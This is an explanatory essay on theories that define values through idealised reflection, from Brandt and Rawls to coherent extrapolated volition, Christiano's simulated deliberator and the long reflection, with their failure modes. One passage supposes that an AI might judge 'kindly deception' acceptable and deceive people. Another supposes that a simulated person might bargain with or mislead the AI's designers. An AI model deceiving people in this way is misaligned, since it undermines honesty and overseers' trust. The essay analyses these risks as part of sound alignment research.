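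Fred's mistake is easy to correct, because he already wants the diamond and is wrong only about where to find it. A harder case is a woman who has wanted for years to be a surgeon, but would lose interest if she realised that she was only trying to impress her father. The realisation would change what she wants for its own sake, rather than her beliefs about how to become a surgeon, and somebody has to decide whether that change would count as a correction. Philosophers who define values by reflection treat at least some changes of this kind as corrections, but they disagree about which ones.

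### Observers and advisers

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed a theory of morality in which an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly. Firth leaves out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right. The observer also has no stake in the matter and no special attachment to anyone, and he is consistent but otherwise a normal human being. He might be a good judge of a dispute between strangers, but he is a poor guide to what a particular woman values because he cares no more about her daughter than about anyone else's. The theories below instead idealise the woman whose values they are trying to define.

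Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his aversion if he often reminded himself how rarely dogs bite. Brandt wanted the procedure to be free of value judgements, so nobody may praise or scold the man while he reflects. That makes the theory fairly precise, but it also allows a prejudice to pass the test if a person's parents instilled it so deeply that no facts would shift it.

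David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to want to want it. The reluctant smoker mentioned earlier desires cigarettes without valuing them. On Lewis's theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. To find out whether a life of solitude is a value, you would imagine the silence and the long winters in detail and then see whether you wanted to want that life. Lewis allowed that different people might have different dispositions, in which case what counts as a value would depend on who "we" are.

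In 1986 Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, partly because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus would presumably want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if he had no interest in drinking anything himself.

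This shift from copying an ideal self to taking its advice matters because the advice can allow for weaknesses that the ideal self doesn't have. Michael Smith illustrates this with a story adapted from Gary Watson. A man has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm, and he would walk over and shake hands. But if he tries to do that while angry, he will probably hit his opponent once he is within reach. A calm adviser who knew this would tell him to leave the court at once.

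Smith's own theory, from 1994, is that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to make her desires fit together in a way she can justify. Smith also thinks that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. If they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind he describes, so his theory depends heavily on a prediction about hypothetical people. David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that attitudes make things valuable should idealise those attitudes at all.

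### Going back and forth

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a method that real people can start using today. A person begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes confidently when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until they fit. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

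Suppose she believes that she must ruin an expensive coat to save a child drowning nearby. She also believes that she may buy such a coat instead of paying to save a child far away, and that distance makes no moral difference. She can't keep all three beliefs. She might conclude that she should give more to charity, or that distance matters after all. The method doesn't determine in advance which she should choose. In the more demanding version, which Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, she also has to consider rival theories and the best arguments for them.

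She could also reach agreement easily by throwing out every judgement that caused trouble. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that reflective equilibrium takes more than a coherent position. A sadist who discarded his few sympathetic impulses would become more coherent, but we wouldn't say that he had thought things through.

Rawls's method resembles what Demski calls the normative notion of values, since any judgement can be revised. It is less useful to someone who needs an answer soon, because it sets no time limit on revision. People who wanted to make idealised reflection a machine's goal therefore had to describe the process precisely enough for the machine to predict its outcome.

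### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky worried that somebody would build a few moral principles into a superintelligent AI and turn out to be wrong. People once thought slavery was normal, and some of our own practices may look just as bad to our descendants. Whoever programs the AI has no special authority to guess which. He proposed that the AI should instead work out what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer.

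The first condition, knowing more, would let Fred pick the right box. The second, thinking faster, would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a simpler way after another week of thought. To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, and justifies this by claiming to protect other people. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore would not include the murder in Fred's volition. The last condition reflects the fact that people grow up among other people, so the AI shouldn't predict what each of us would think in isolation.

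Yudkowsky describes some ways to track how these predictions can go wrong. A person's volition has "spread" when the AI can't predict it, and "muddle" when it is inconsistent, as when she wouldn't want a banana if she had one but would complain if she didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to her as she is now. She would readily agree with a volition at short distance but find one at long distance incomprehensible.

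The AI acts only where people's volitions cohere, meaning that many people agree strongly and clearly and few strongly object. Yudkowsky does not want a simple majority vote. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If each weak preference counted as 1 and each strong one as 7, the minority would win by 70 to 60, though Yudkowsky gives no such weights.

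The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

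Two days after writing the essay, he had second thoughts about these rules. A rule requiring broad agreement could keep the original procedure in place even if humanity would prefer a different one. He had come to see coherent extrapolated volition as a starting point for finding out what procedure people would want instead. They might choose a constitution, or no AI at all. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the aim as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and then replacing the AI's code with whatever has the most coherent support among them.

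Defining values this way lets programmers avoid settling what is right, and the procedure can later correct some of their mistakes. But Yudkowsky says that the initial procedure must be well defined and must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. Giving it the right name doesn't help, since a programmer could give the same name to a procedure that treated a person as a potted plant and read their wishes from the movement of the leaves. Yudkowsky also admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards.

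Extrapolating people's values also requires assuming some values at the start. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that "if we knew more, thought faster" already assumes that accuracy and competence are good. It proposes making these explicit requirements, because people can check them today, and adding honesty. Extrapolation doesn't guarantee honesty, since an AI might conclude that idealised people would approve of some kindly deception and then deceive us. Other critics doubt that there is an endpoint to predict. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent one, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to picture humanity as having a hidden goal for an AI to discover.

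Yudkowsky never recommended that people treat each other this way. He thinks that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, you should accept the disagreement, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. In 2022 he wrote that making the first really powerful AI act on humanity's extrapolated volition is far too difficult to attempt.

### A simulated person with centuries to spare

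The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for telling an AI how to find its goal instead of telling it the goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to do this with mathematical precision. The two main parts of his definition are a mathematical model of a particular person's brain and a simulated environment in which that person has enormous computing power and as long as he needs to think. The person eventually writes down a utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise that function, whatever it is.

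Nobody has to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", a number that is exactly defined even though nobody could count the primes. Mathematicians can still estimate that about one in 10^30 numbers below that limit is prime. Similarly, an AI might be fairly confident that the person would not recommend killing everyone, long before it could work out his full answer. It would need to assign sensible probabilities to the possible results of a calculation it cannot finish, which is the kind of problem logical induction addresses.

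*The formal goal is a pointer* defends a similar plan, called QACI, against the objection that no computer could carry out the calculation. It argues that we don't have to know our values to define an AI's goal, because we only have to point to them accurately and the AI can work out the rest. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about computing power, but it makes the plan depend entirely on how accurately we point to our values.

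Christiano's definition leaves open many choices about how to model the person who deliberates, such as whether to include hunger. A hungry person is less generous and thinks less clearly, but someone who had never felt hunger might care less about people who do. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every such choice about the model is also a choice about ethics. Someone must also choose which person to model and how long he deliberates. If he might go mad or drift away from his values during those centuries, someone must define madness and drift and decide how the AI should respond to them.

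One way to avoid making these choices is to ask people how they would like to reflect. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested doing this in two stages. The AI would first learn what sort of life a person wants while she works out her values, perhaps a safe one with good company and help with philosophy. It would then learn her values only from the lives that fit this description. Rohin Shah replied that this treats people as possibly mistaken about everything except how they want to reflect. They could be mistaken about that too, for example if they say they want an AI to leave their opinions alone when they would do better to let it argue with them. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go, and said he wanted to be left alone only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely.

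Christiano claimed only that his definition was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He later proposed HCH, which replaces most of the thinking time with a very large number of helpers.

### Ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years

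William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two philosophers who write about the long-term future, want humanity to actually do the reflecting. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill described a period in which people have reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing and have technology far better than ours, but hold off on settling other stars or committing civilisation to any one path. Perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He thought this a short delay if humanity might survive for billions of years.

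Ord gave the long reflection a central place in *The Precipice* (2020). He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then reflect on what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve it. He expects most people to get on with other projects during the reflection, and many to take only a passing interest in the debate.

This proposal avoids some of the difficulties in Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. Nobody has to simulate a brain or predict what people would say, and the people who reach the conclusions will live with them. They can also try out different ways of living. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggests that different societies should do this, and that fairly free migration would provide some evidence about which ways are better.

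But people would have to agree on the rules before they had finished thinking. MacAskill wants to discourage lying and brainwashing, which seems sensible, but the line between brainwashing and a moving speech is itself a matter of values. He also wants to stop any one culture from dominating the rest, perhaps by limiting each country's population, which could conflict with his use of migration as evidence. If one society were so much better than the others that it reached the limit, people would have to stop moving there, and migration would no longer measure how much they preferred it. Someone would also need enough power to stop a group from leaving for another star in year 300, and would have to be willing to give up that power when the reflection ended.

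MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, when he says we may have to fix some institutions and ideas in place now to keep the future open. He also says in the book that nothing like the long reflection is likely to happen, and treats it as an ideal to approximate. More recently he has written about "viatopia", a society in a good position to steer itself towards a very good future, even if nobody can yet say what that future is. A society engaged in a long reflection would be one example, but others might never set aside a fixed period for reflection.

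## What could go wrong if someone reflected for a very long time?

Most of the definitions above assume that thinking for longer brings a person closer to what she values. Demski doubts this, because the person might go mad or her values might drift. We would probably notice if she went mad, but drift is harder to spot, since someone whose values have drifted may be calm, clever and sure that she has made progress.

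Madness is mainly a risk in Christiano's definition, where one simulated person deliberates for as long as necessary. In MacAskill and Ord's long reflection, billions of people live ordinary lives and pass the debate on to their children. Nobody has to stay sane for longer than a normal lifetime, but people's values could still drift.

### Five hundred years alone

Suppose Christiano's simulated person deliberates for 500 years. The longest human life on record, Jeanne Calment's, lasted 122 years. Even if the simulation left out the ageing of brain cells, nobody knows how a human mind would cope with several extra lifetimes of memories. He might forget why he held his early views, or settle into habits of thought that he could no longer change. He will also be lonely unless someone simulates company for him, and he may get very bored.

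Isolation can affect people quickly. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid male students to lie on a bed in a small room, wearing goggles that let in light but no shapes. Most lasted only a few days, and many began to see things that weren't there. Woodburn Heron reported in 1957 that recordings arguing for ghosts and telepathy changed students' beliefs more if they listened in isolation. Someone who spent a long time alone weighing up arguments might likewise become too easy to persuade.

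People do much better with company and something to do. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that two of them showed no distress or disturbed behaviour, and another two accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people who had spent a winter in Antarctica and found that about 5% had developed a psychiatric disorder.

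These figures are hard to extrapolate to 500 years. If everyone runs a 5% risk each year, the chance of never breaking down in 500 years is less than one in 100 billion. But perhaps 5% of people are vulnerable and show it in their first winter, in which case the other 95% might be fine indefinitely. The Antarctic figure is consistent with both possibilities. Expeditions also screen their crews, who know roughly when they will go home. No study could cover some features of the simulated person's life, such as almost unlimited computing power or the ability to experiment on his own mind.

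The definition could exclude a mad person's answer, but madness may be hard to recognise. Someone who had reflected for 400 years might sound mad to us because he had understood something we hadn't.

### Working out that you are simulated

Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that the reflecting person might conclude that he is in a simulation, and act differently because of it. He would have good reason to think so, since he would be living in a strange world with an impossibly powerful computer. His instructions could tell him the truth, but he couldn't check who was running the simulation or what they would do with his answer. He might write whatever he thought would please them, withhold his answer to bargain with them, or decide that nothing he wrote could matter. The AI would then maximise a utility function that reflected his guesses about the people running the simulation more than his values.

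This problem remains even though nobody has to run the simulation. The AI's goal is whatever the simulated person would write, and he would write it believing that he exists.

Wei Dai, a longtime AI safety writer, raised a related worry about selfishness. Suppose a man wants above all to be comfortable. When his simulated copy thinks about "my comfort", it means its own. The copy could write a utility function that rewards the AI for running the simulation forever and filling it with luxuries, while the real man gets nothing. The copy might also delay giving an answer for as long as possible if answering would end the simulation.

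A selfish copy would also avoid some experiences that he ought to have. The journalist Christopher Hitchens doubted that waterboarding was torture until 2008, when he volunteered to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. A simulated person deciding whether to allow waterboarding in the real world could learn a lot by trying it, but he would have to suffer it himself.

One fix, suggested by Railton's test for Lonnie-Plus, is to ask the simulated person to answer as if he were about to wake up as the real one. This would work if he took the instruction seriously, and he might, since many trustees look after other people's money honestly. But after 500 years, he may not feel much connection to the man he came from. Dai's worry arises only if selfishness survives reflection, and we don't know whether it would.

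### Mahatma Armstrong

A person could avoid all these problems and still end up with terrible values. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines that he wants to be more compassionate and changes himself accordingly, which makes him want to be more compassionate still. One version of him extends equal concern to every sentient creature. Nobody can say exactly where sentience stops, so a later version extends that concern to everything alive. In the ending Armstrong described on a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, he comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as well, and finally removes the people because they can damage mountains.

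Each version of the person approves of the next, but the first would be horrified by the last. The story is a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal because one of its conditions is that we be "more the people we wished we were", and each version is trying to become the person they wish they were.

Yudkowsky commented that he would show the story to the AI as an example of what not to do. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Another commenter continued the joke by having the programmer say he isn't smart enough to answer and ask the AI to make him smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

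Other readers tried to identify the step where the reasoning went wrong. One picked the first step, because people think they should say "more altruism" without quite knowing what they mean by it. Another picked the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third pointed out that a blurry boundary around sentience doesn't make everything equally sentient, which is surely right. A more intelligent version of Armstrong might have noticed this too. But Armstrong says his example was purely illustrative, and finding the mistake in it doesn't give us a rule for finding mistakes in other cases.

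A toy model shows how small steps can add up. Suppose that each step keeps 99% of the values a person had just before it, and that a value never comes back once she has lost it. After n steps, she keeps 0.99ⁿ of her original values:

| Steps | Share of original values left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

At every step, she could compare herself with her previous version and find almost nothing to complain about.

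Real values don't divide into equal units, and people sometimes recover the ones they have lost. Suppose that at each step she also regains 4% of the original values that are missing. The share she keeps then settles at 0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 80%. The long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anything restores the values she loses.

### How values get lost

Some arguments are wrong but convincing. If one argument in a thousand would persuade someone of something false, and she considers a thousand of them, she has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. This matters little if she finds the mistake later. But some bad arguments include a reason to ignore criticism, such as the claim that only cowards doubt the conclusion. She would be slower to give these up, so they would tend to accumulate. Christiano thinks deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating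 someone's values.

Dai worries about situations far from ordinary experience. In 2018 he compared people to machine-learning systems, which can do well on data that resemble their training examples and fail badly on anything else. He suspects that people, too, behave sensibly only within a small and hard-to-define range of situations. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to have feelings, switching it off might be mass murder, but leaving it on might waste resources that could do much more good elsewhere. Our moral instincts developed without cases like this, and someone who reflected for centuries would presumably think of stranger ones.

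Rohin Shah replied that people can also reason explicitly, which has served them well in places very unlike the ones they evolved in. This reasoning might help them notice when their instincts were misleading them. Another commenter thought that reasoning was the danger and instincts kept it in check. A person's grand theory may imply that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, while she feels that killing them is wrong. Dai thinks that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but that both can go wrong in the same direction because people are good at reasoning their way to what they already want. He cites cults and Nazism as possible examples.

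Someone who reflected for a very long time could also lose values in a more respectable way, by simplifying them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes this in *Value systematization* as learning to see one's old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, his clearest example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and treat honesty or fairness as ways to achieve it. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The simpler moral theory gives clear answers where the old intuitions gave none, but people who adopt it have to accept some conclusions they would once have found repugnant.

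Physicists can test relativity against observations. For values, Ngo suggests that the counterweight to systematising is "conservatism", the desire to keep the values and goals one already has. Mahatma Armstrong had very little of it. Most people have more, and Ngo notes that we rarely feel any urge to systematise our taste in food. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. Someone who wants to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause, or someone who values friendship may come to care mainly about particular friends. They might lose some of their original concern this way too.

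Armstrong thinks that aiming for consistency makes this problem worse. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple preferences reach reflective equilibrium easily, and so does someone who doesn't care about anything. He sees no reason why the mess of preferences in a human brain should lead to a simple equilibrium, and would rather keep the mess than risk losing something valuable. This is a good reason not to treat consistency as the goal, but it is slightly unfair to Rawls's method. As a commenter on Armstrong's story pointed out, a person seeking reflective equilibrium can revise her ideals as well as her desires. Mahatma Armstrong could have given up his ideal of compassion when it implied that he should value rocks as much as people.

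### How much do adults' values change?

Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and reported in 2016 that their values were fairly stable. Anat Bardi and colleagues found in 2009 that when one value does become more important to someone, compatible values tend to become more important too, and conflicting ones less important. For example, someone who comes to care more about power will probably also care more about achievement and less about equality.

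Three years is short, but a much longer study also found a lot of stability. In the 1930s, Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom came from conservative families and became more liberal as students. He and his colleagues followed up around 1960 and in 1984 and found that most had broadly kept the politics they left college with.

This is reassuring about ordinary lives, but less so about a person thinking alone, because Newcomb believed the women had kept their views partly by choosing husbands and friends who shared them. The women's change at college also shows how much new company can alter a person's views in four years.

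People may be poor judges of how much they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, people rated how much they cared about values such as success and security, then either recalled how they would have answered ten years earlier or predicted how they would answer ten years later. People expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered changing over the same decade of life. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion.

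The three psychologists compared predictions with memories, and people may remember more change than there was. For personality, they checked the memories against a survey that had tested the same people twice, about ten years apart, but they had no such check for values. Predictions can also understate change for a statistical reason. If you think your concern for security is equally likely to rise or fall by one point, your best single prediction is that it will stay the same, even though you are certain it will change. The size of the illusion is therefore uncertain, but if it is real, people who plan their own reflection will tend to allow for too little drift.

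### Telling drift from learning

Reflection would be pointless if every change in values counted as drift. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people want to keep improving morally, and that he hadn't found a full account of how such improvement differs from random drift.

We can't always distinguish learning from drift by asking whether someone's means or ends changed. Fred's case is simple because he wanted the diamond all along and only changed his means of getting it. But the would-be surgeon's realisation about her father changes one of her ends and still looks like learning. *Value systematization* also argues that we can't clearly separate motives into means and ends.

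We could instead ask whether the earlier self would approve of the new values, whether the later self does, or whether the change came about in a good way. Here is how these tests handle three cases:

| Change | Would the earlier self approve? | Does the later self approve? | Was the process good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racist loses his prejudice after years of friendship and argument | No | Yes | Yes |
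| A cult deprives a recruit of sleep until she adores its leader | No | Yes | No |
| Armstrong comes to value rocks as much as people | No | Yes | Debatable |

A commenter on Armstrong's story suggested that the AI should refuse to change a person's values if she would now object to where the change would eventually lead. This rule would have saved Armstrong from the rocks, but the commenter admitted that it would also keep a committed racist racist forever. Another reader pictured an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would come next. A third imagined children who learn that adults care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve the "problem of growing up".

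Relaxing the rule so that each version needs approval only from the one just before it would not have stopped Armstrong, because every version of him had that approval. We could also let the later self argue his case to the earlier one and accept the new values if he wins, but a much cleverer person might win by manipulation, and might even consider hypnosis a polite way to talk to less intelligent people. The racist's critic suggested limiting the AI to two or three steps of extrapolation. In the toy model, three steps preserve 97% of a person's values. This limit would probably keep Armstrong away from the rocks, but it would also rule out anything that takes longer to learn.

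Approval by the later self is a weaker test, because the recruit also approves of their new values. Armstrong says that with enough pressure, some future version of himself would be a Nazi, and he doesn't want to endorse that man's preferences now. Disapproval is more useful, because if someone regrets how her values have changed and can't change them back, something has probably gone wrong.

The third test gives the right answers about the racist and the recruit, but it can't settle Armstrong's case until we decide what good reasoning is. Nobody drugged him or kept him awake, and he only drew the conclusions his ideals seemed to imply. We can object that he argued badly about sentience, but that relies on our own standards of argument, and he may have revised his. Fixing the standard in advance would prevent him from ever discovering that it was wrong, but if he is free to revise it, it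 may change along with the rest of his views.

Armstrong suggests combining the tests. He would keep tying the later selves to the starting point, so that "compassion" keeps the meaning it had for the first one. He might also average a person's present preferences with those of her reasonable future selves, if we can define "reasonable". With equal weights, her present values would always count for half. This protects fairly well against disaster, but the racist's prejudice would also count for half, however much he had learned.

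### Making reflection safer

Christiano's main reply to such worries is that the person can choose the conditions she reflects under. If she thinks that living abroad or having children would improve her views, she can do that first. Dai agrees that this is an advantage over real life, where people have to respond to strange situations before they are ready. She could also take holidays, see friends and sleep properly, which should make a breakdown less likely. But, as Shah said of a similar plan, she could be mistaken about how to reflect. Rest also won't protect her from drift, since she could still accept a bad argument when well rested.

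Fresh copies might deal with exhaustion altogether. Suppose each copy of the original person works for a month, leaves notes and stops. Five hundred years of thought would then take 6,000 copies, none of whom would be more than a month older than the original. Each would begin with her values and could object if the notes had become sinister. The weakness is the notes. A convincing mistake can survive in writing as easily as a good idea, and a later copy may have no time to check the reasoning of thousands of earlier ones. Some insights also won't fit into notes. Hitchens had surely read that waterboarding was horrible, and he still learned something by undergoing it. (Dividing the work among many copies at once raises further problems, which come up later with HCH.)

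Another precaution is to save a copy of the person at regular intervals and compare each copy with the original. In the toy model, an alarm that sounds when she has lost a fifth of her original values would go off at step 23. Someone would then have to decide whether she had drifted or learned. Her original self hasn't done the thinking that led to the change, even though she is the obvious judge. If she always restores the earlier version, reflection can never go past step 22.

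We could also run the reflection several times separately and compare the answers, which is a good way to catch accidental failures. If the person has a 10% chance of going mad in each run, and these failures are independent, the chance that she goes mad in at least five out of nine runs is about one in 1,100. But every run starts from the same person. If a bad argument appeals to her weaknesses, it may fool her in all nine, and the matching answers would make us more confident in a mistake.

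Even if people with very different values ended up agreeing, we couldn't be sure that they had learned anything. In the comments on his story, Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points leading to only a thousand endpoints. He took this to show that the process was flawed, since the result would depend more on the process than on what people cared about at the start. Another commenter replied that there might be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points, as in many searches for the best solution to a problem. Either could be right, and we can't tell which by counting the endpoints. If people reached different conclusions instead, and nobody seemed to have gone mad, we would need some other reason to trust one conclusion over the rest.

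## Would different ways of idealising a person agree?

Even if the simulated person stays sane for all 500 years and never falls for a bad argument, he might reach one conclusion if he started with novels and another if he started with economics textbooks. Both versions would be calm and well informed, and each might think the other had missed something. Anyone who defines the person's values as what he would want on reflection then has to say which process of reflection counts.

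Perhaps it wouldn't matter which books he read first if he eventually knew everything. Railton, for example, gives Lonnie-Plus complete knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances. But in the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could have all the knowledge such theories require.

### Living every life

Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and explains part of their appeal. A woman torn between law and philosophy may have no way to rank the two careers. Her ideal adviser, who knows exactly what each would be like, could presumably rank them, so one career might be better for her even if she never finds out which.

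According to Sobel, though, a person can judge some lives only after living them. Even a long description of a convent may not convey what prayer means to a nun after thirty years. So the adviser has to live as a nun, a lawyer, a soldier and everything else the woman might become, and then compare those lives.

She could live these lives one after another and remember them all, but each would change how she experienced the next. If she enters the convent after a career as a soldier, she will experience it differently from the woman she is advising, who has never been a soldier.

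Sobel thought amnesia was the more plausible method. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next, and all the memories return at the end. But remembering a life from outside isn't much like living it. When the adviser recalls a nun's devotion alongside the memories of a hundred atheists, she may find it quaint, though it was central to the nun's life. The adviser might also go mad. The forum user crazy88, who wrote up Sobel's objections with a co-author, considers requiring her to stay sane. But anyone similar enough to the real woman might go mad, in which case a sane adviser would be too different to speak for her.

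Rosati doubts that the comparison makes sense. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change your tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of not noticing them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks this kind of argument succeeds against the theory as its defenders usually state it. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a being with unlimited time might not see why anyone would hurry home to a sick friend.

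Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests that the adviser could know everything the woman is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern disputes a different premise, that the adviser must never make a mistake. If she may sometimes err, her imperfect memories matter much less. One reader added that we judge lives all the time. If Alice spends her only day reading a good book and Bob spends his being beaten up, Alice has the better life. Another reader answered that being able to settle easy cases doesn't mean you can settle them all. Anyone can see that a computer program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

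Both readers are right, and how serious the objection is depends on what the adviser is for. If she only gives advice, she can be useless about nuns and still worth consulting about baboons. If her opinion is what makes one life better than another, we can't say she was wrong about the nun, because no fact apart from her opinion could make it wrong.

### A committee of advisers

The woman will also change as she ages, so an idealised version of her at 25 may disagree with one of her at 65. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Borrowing an idea from Nick Bostrom, crazy88 and the co-author suggest putting many versions of her into a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. The members don't need amnesia, because none of them has to live every life.

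The rules of the parliament could still decide the result. Here are three versions of her, with their rankings of three lives:

| Age of adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Travel | Family | Scholarship |
| 45 | Family | Scholarship | Travel |
| 65 | Scholarship | Travel | Family |

Two of the three versions prefer travel to family, two prefer family to scholarship, and two prefer scholarship to travel. The same circular majorities can arise when one person's rankings vary from day to day. If the parliament votes on two lives first and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. Trading votes might break the deadlock, but the outcome would then depend on how strongly each version cares, and there is no common scale for comparing the strength of their preferences.

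Somebody also has to choose the parliament's members. crazy88 and the co-author point out that if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, a random selection would produce a mostly insane parliament. They would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted, but they don't claim that the parliament defines what is good for her.

### Becoming someone else

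In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a related problem that arises even without a superhuman adviser. She imagines that you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it, they love it, and they tell you that a human can't understand what it is like. You can't work out how much you would enjoy it, because you have never experienced anything similar. You also can't fully rely on your friends' word, because becoming vampires changed what they care about.

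Paul thinks that having a first child may teach you something you couldn't have learned in any other way, and may also change your preferences. *The Transformative Experience* describes such decisions as your current self trying to choose what will be best for a future self. The future self who has the child may be delighted, but the one who doesn't may be equally delighted to have slept well and finished her novel. Both will have thought carefully, and each will approve of the choice that produced her.

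A person can also come to prefer whichever option she didn't choose. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. Here too, her answer depends on which option she has tried when she is asked.

Even an adviser who reached a definite answer might not have much authority over the real person. Norlin, summarising Rosati, describes a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. An adviser would need empathy to understand what this is like for them, but the woman herself may have none, and she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than a chocolate-hater cares what a chocolate-lover would order. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the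 woman wishes she were kinder, the adviser appeals to something she cares about. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help with people who have no such wish.

Shemmer describes a man whose fully informed self has converted to a religion. The facts permitted the conversion but didn't require it. The convert wants the original man to convert too, but the original man sees no reason to.

Shemmer points out that it would be circular to tell the adviser to set aside his own tastes, as a sensible friend would, and want whatever is best for the man he is advising. Telling him to be benevolent means telling him to promote the man's well-being, which the adviser's wishes were meant to define.

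### The same facts in a different order

J. David Velleman's 1988 objection to Brandt's theory is that the way we present facts affects the desires they produce. A smoker might learn of the same health risk from a table of death rates, photographs of diseased lungs, or an afternoon with a dying man, but perhaps only the last would make him want to stop. Brandt says that the facts should be vivid, but a film about the pleasures of smoking with friends could be vivid too, and nobody has identified the one correct way to present a fact. Loeb (1995) pursues a similar objection and concludes that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach.

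The order of presentation can matter as much as the style. Imagine a woman owns two books, one in favour of treating everybody's interests equally and one in favour of putting family first. She picks one at random, enjoys it, and buys another that argues the same way. She repeats this until she owns 100 books. By then, another book makes little difference to the balance, and she would say her views had settled. But the number of books on the impartial side is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. If two copies of her do this separately, there is a 24% chance that their shares of impartial books differ by more than 50 percentage points.

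People don't choose all their reading this way, and a good procedure would make both copies read the other side's books. That would help only if the later books could undo the effects of the earlier ones.

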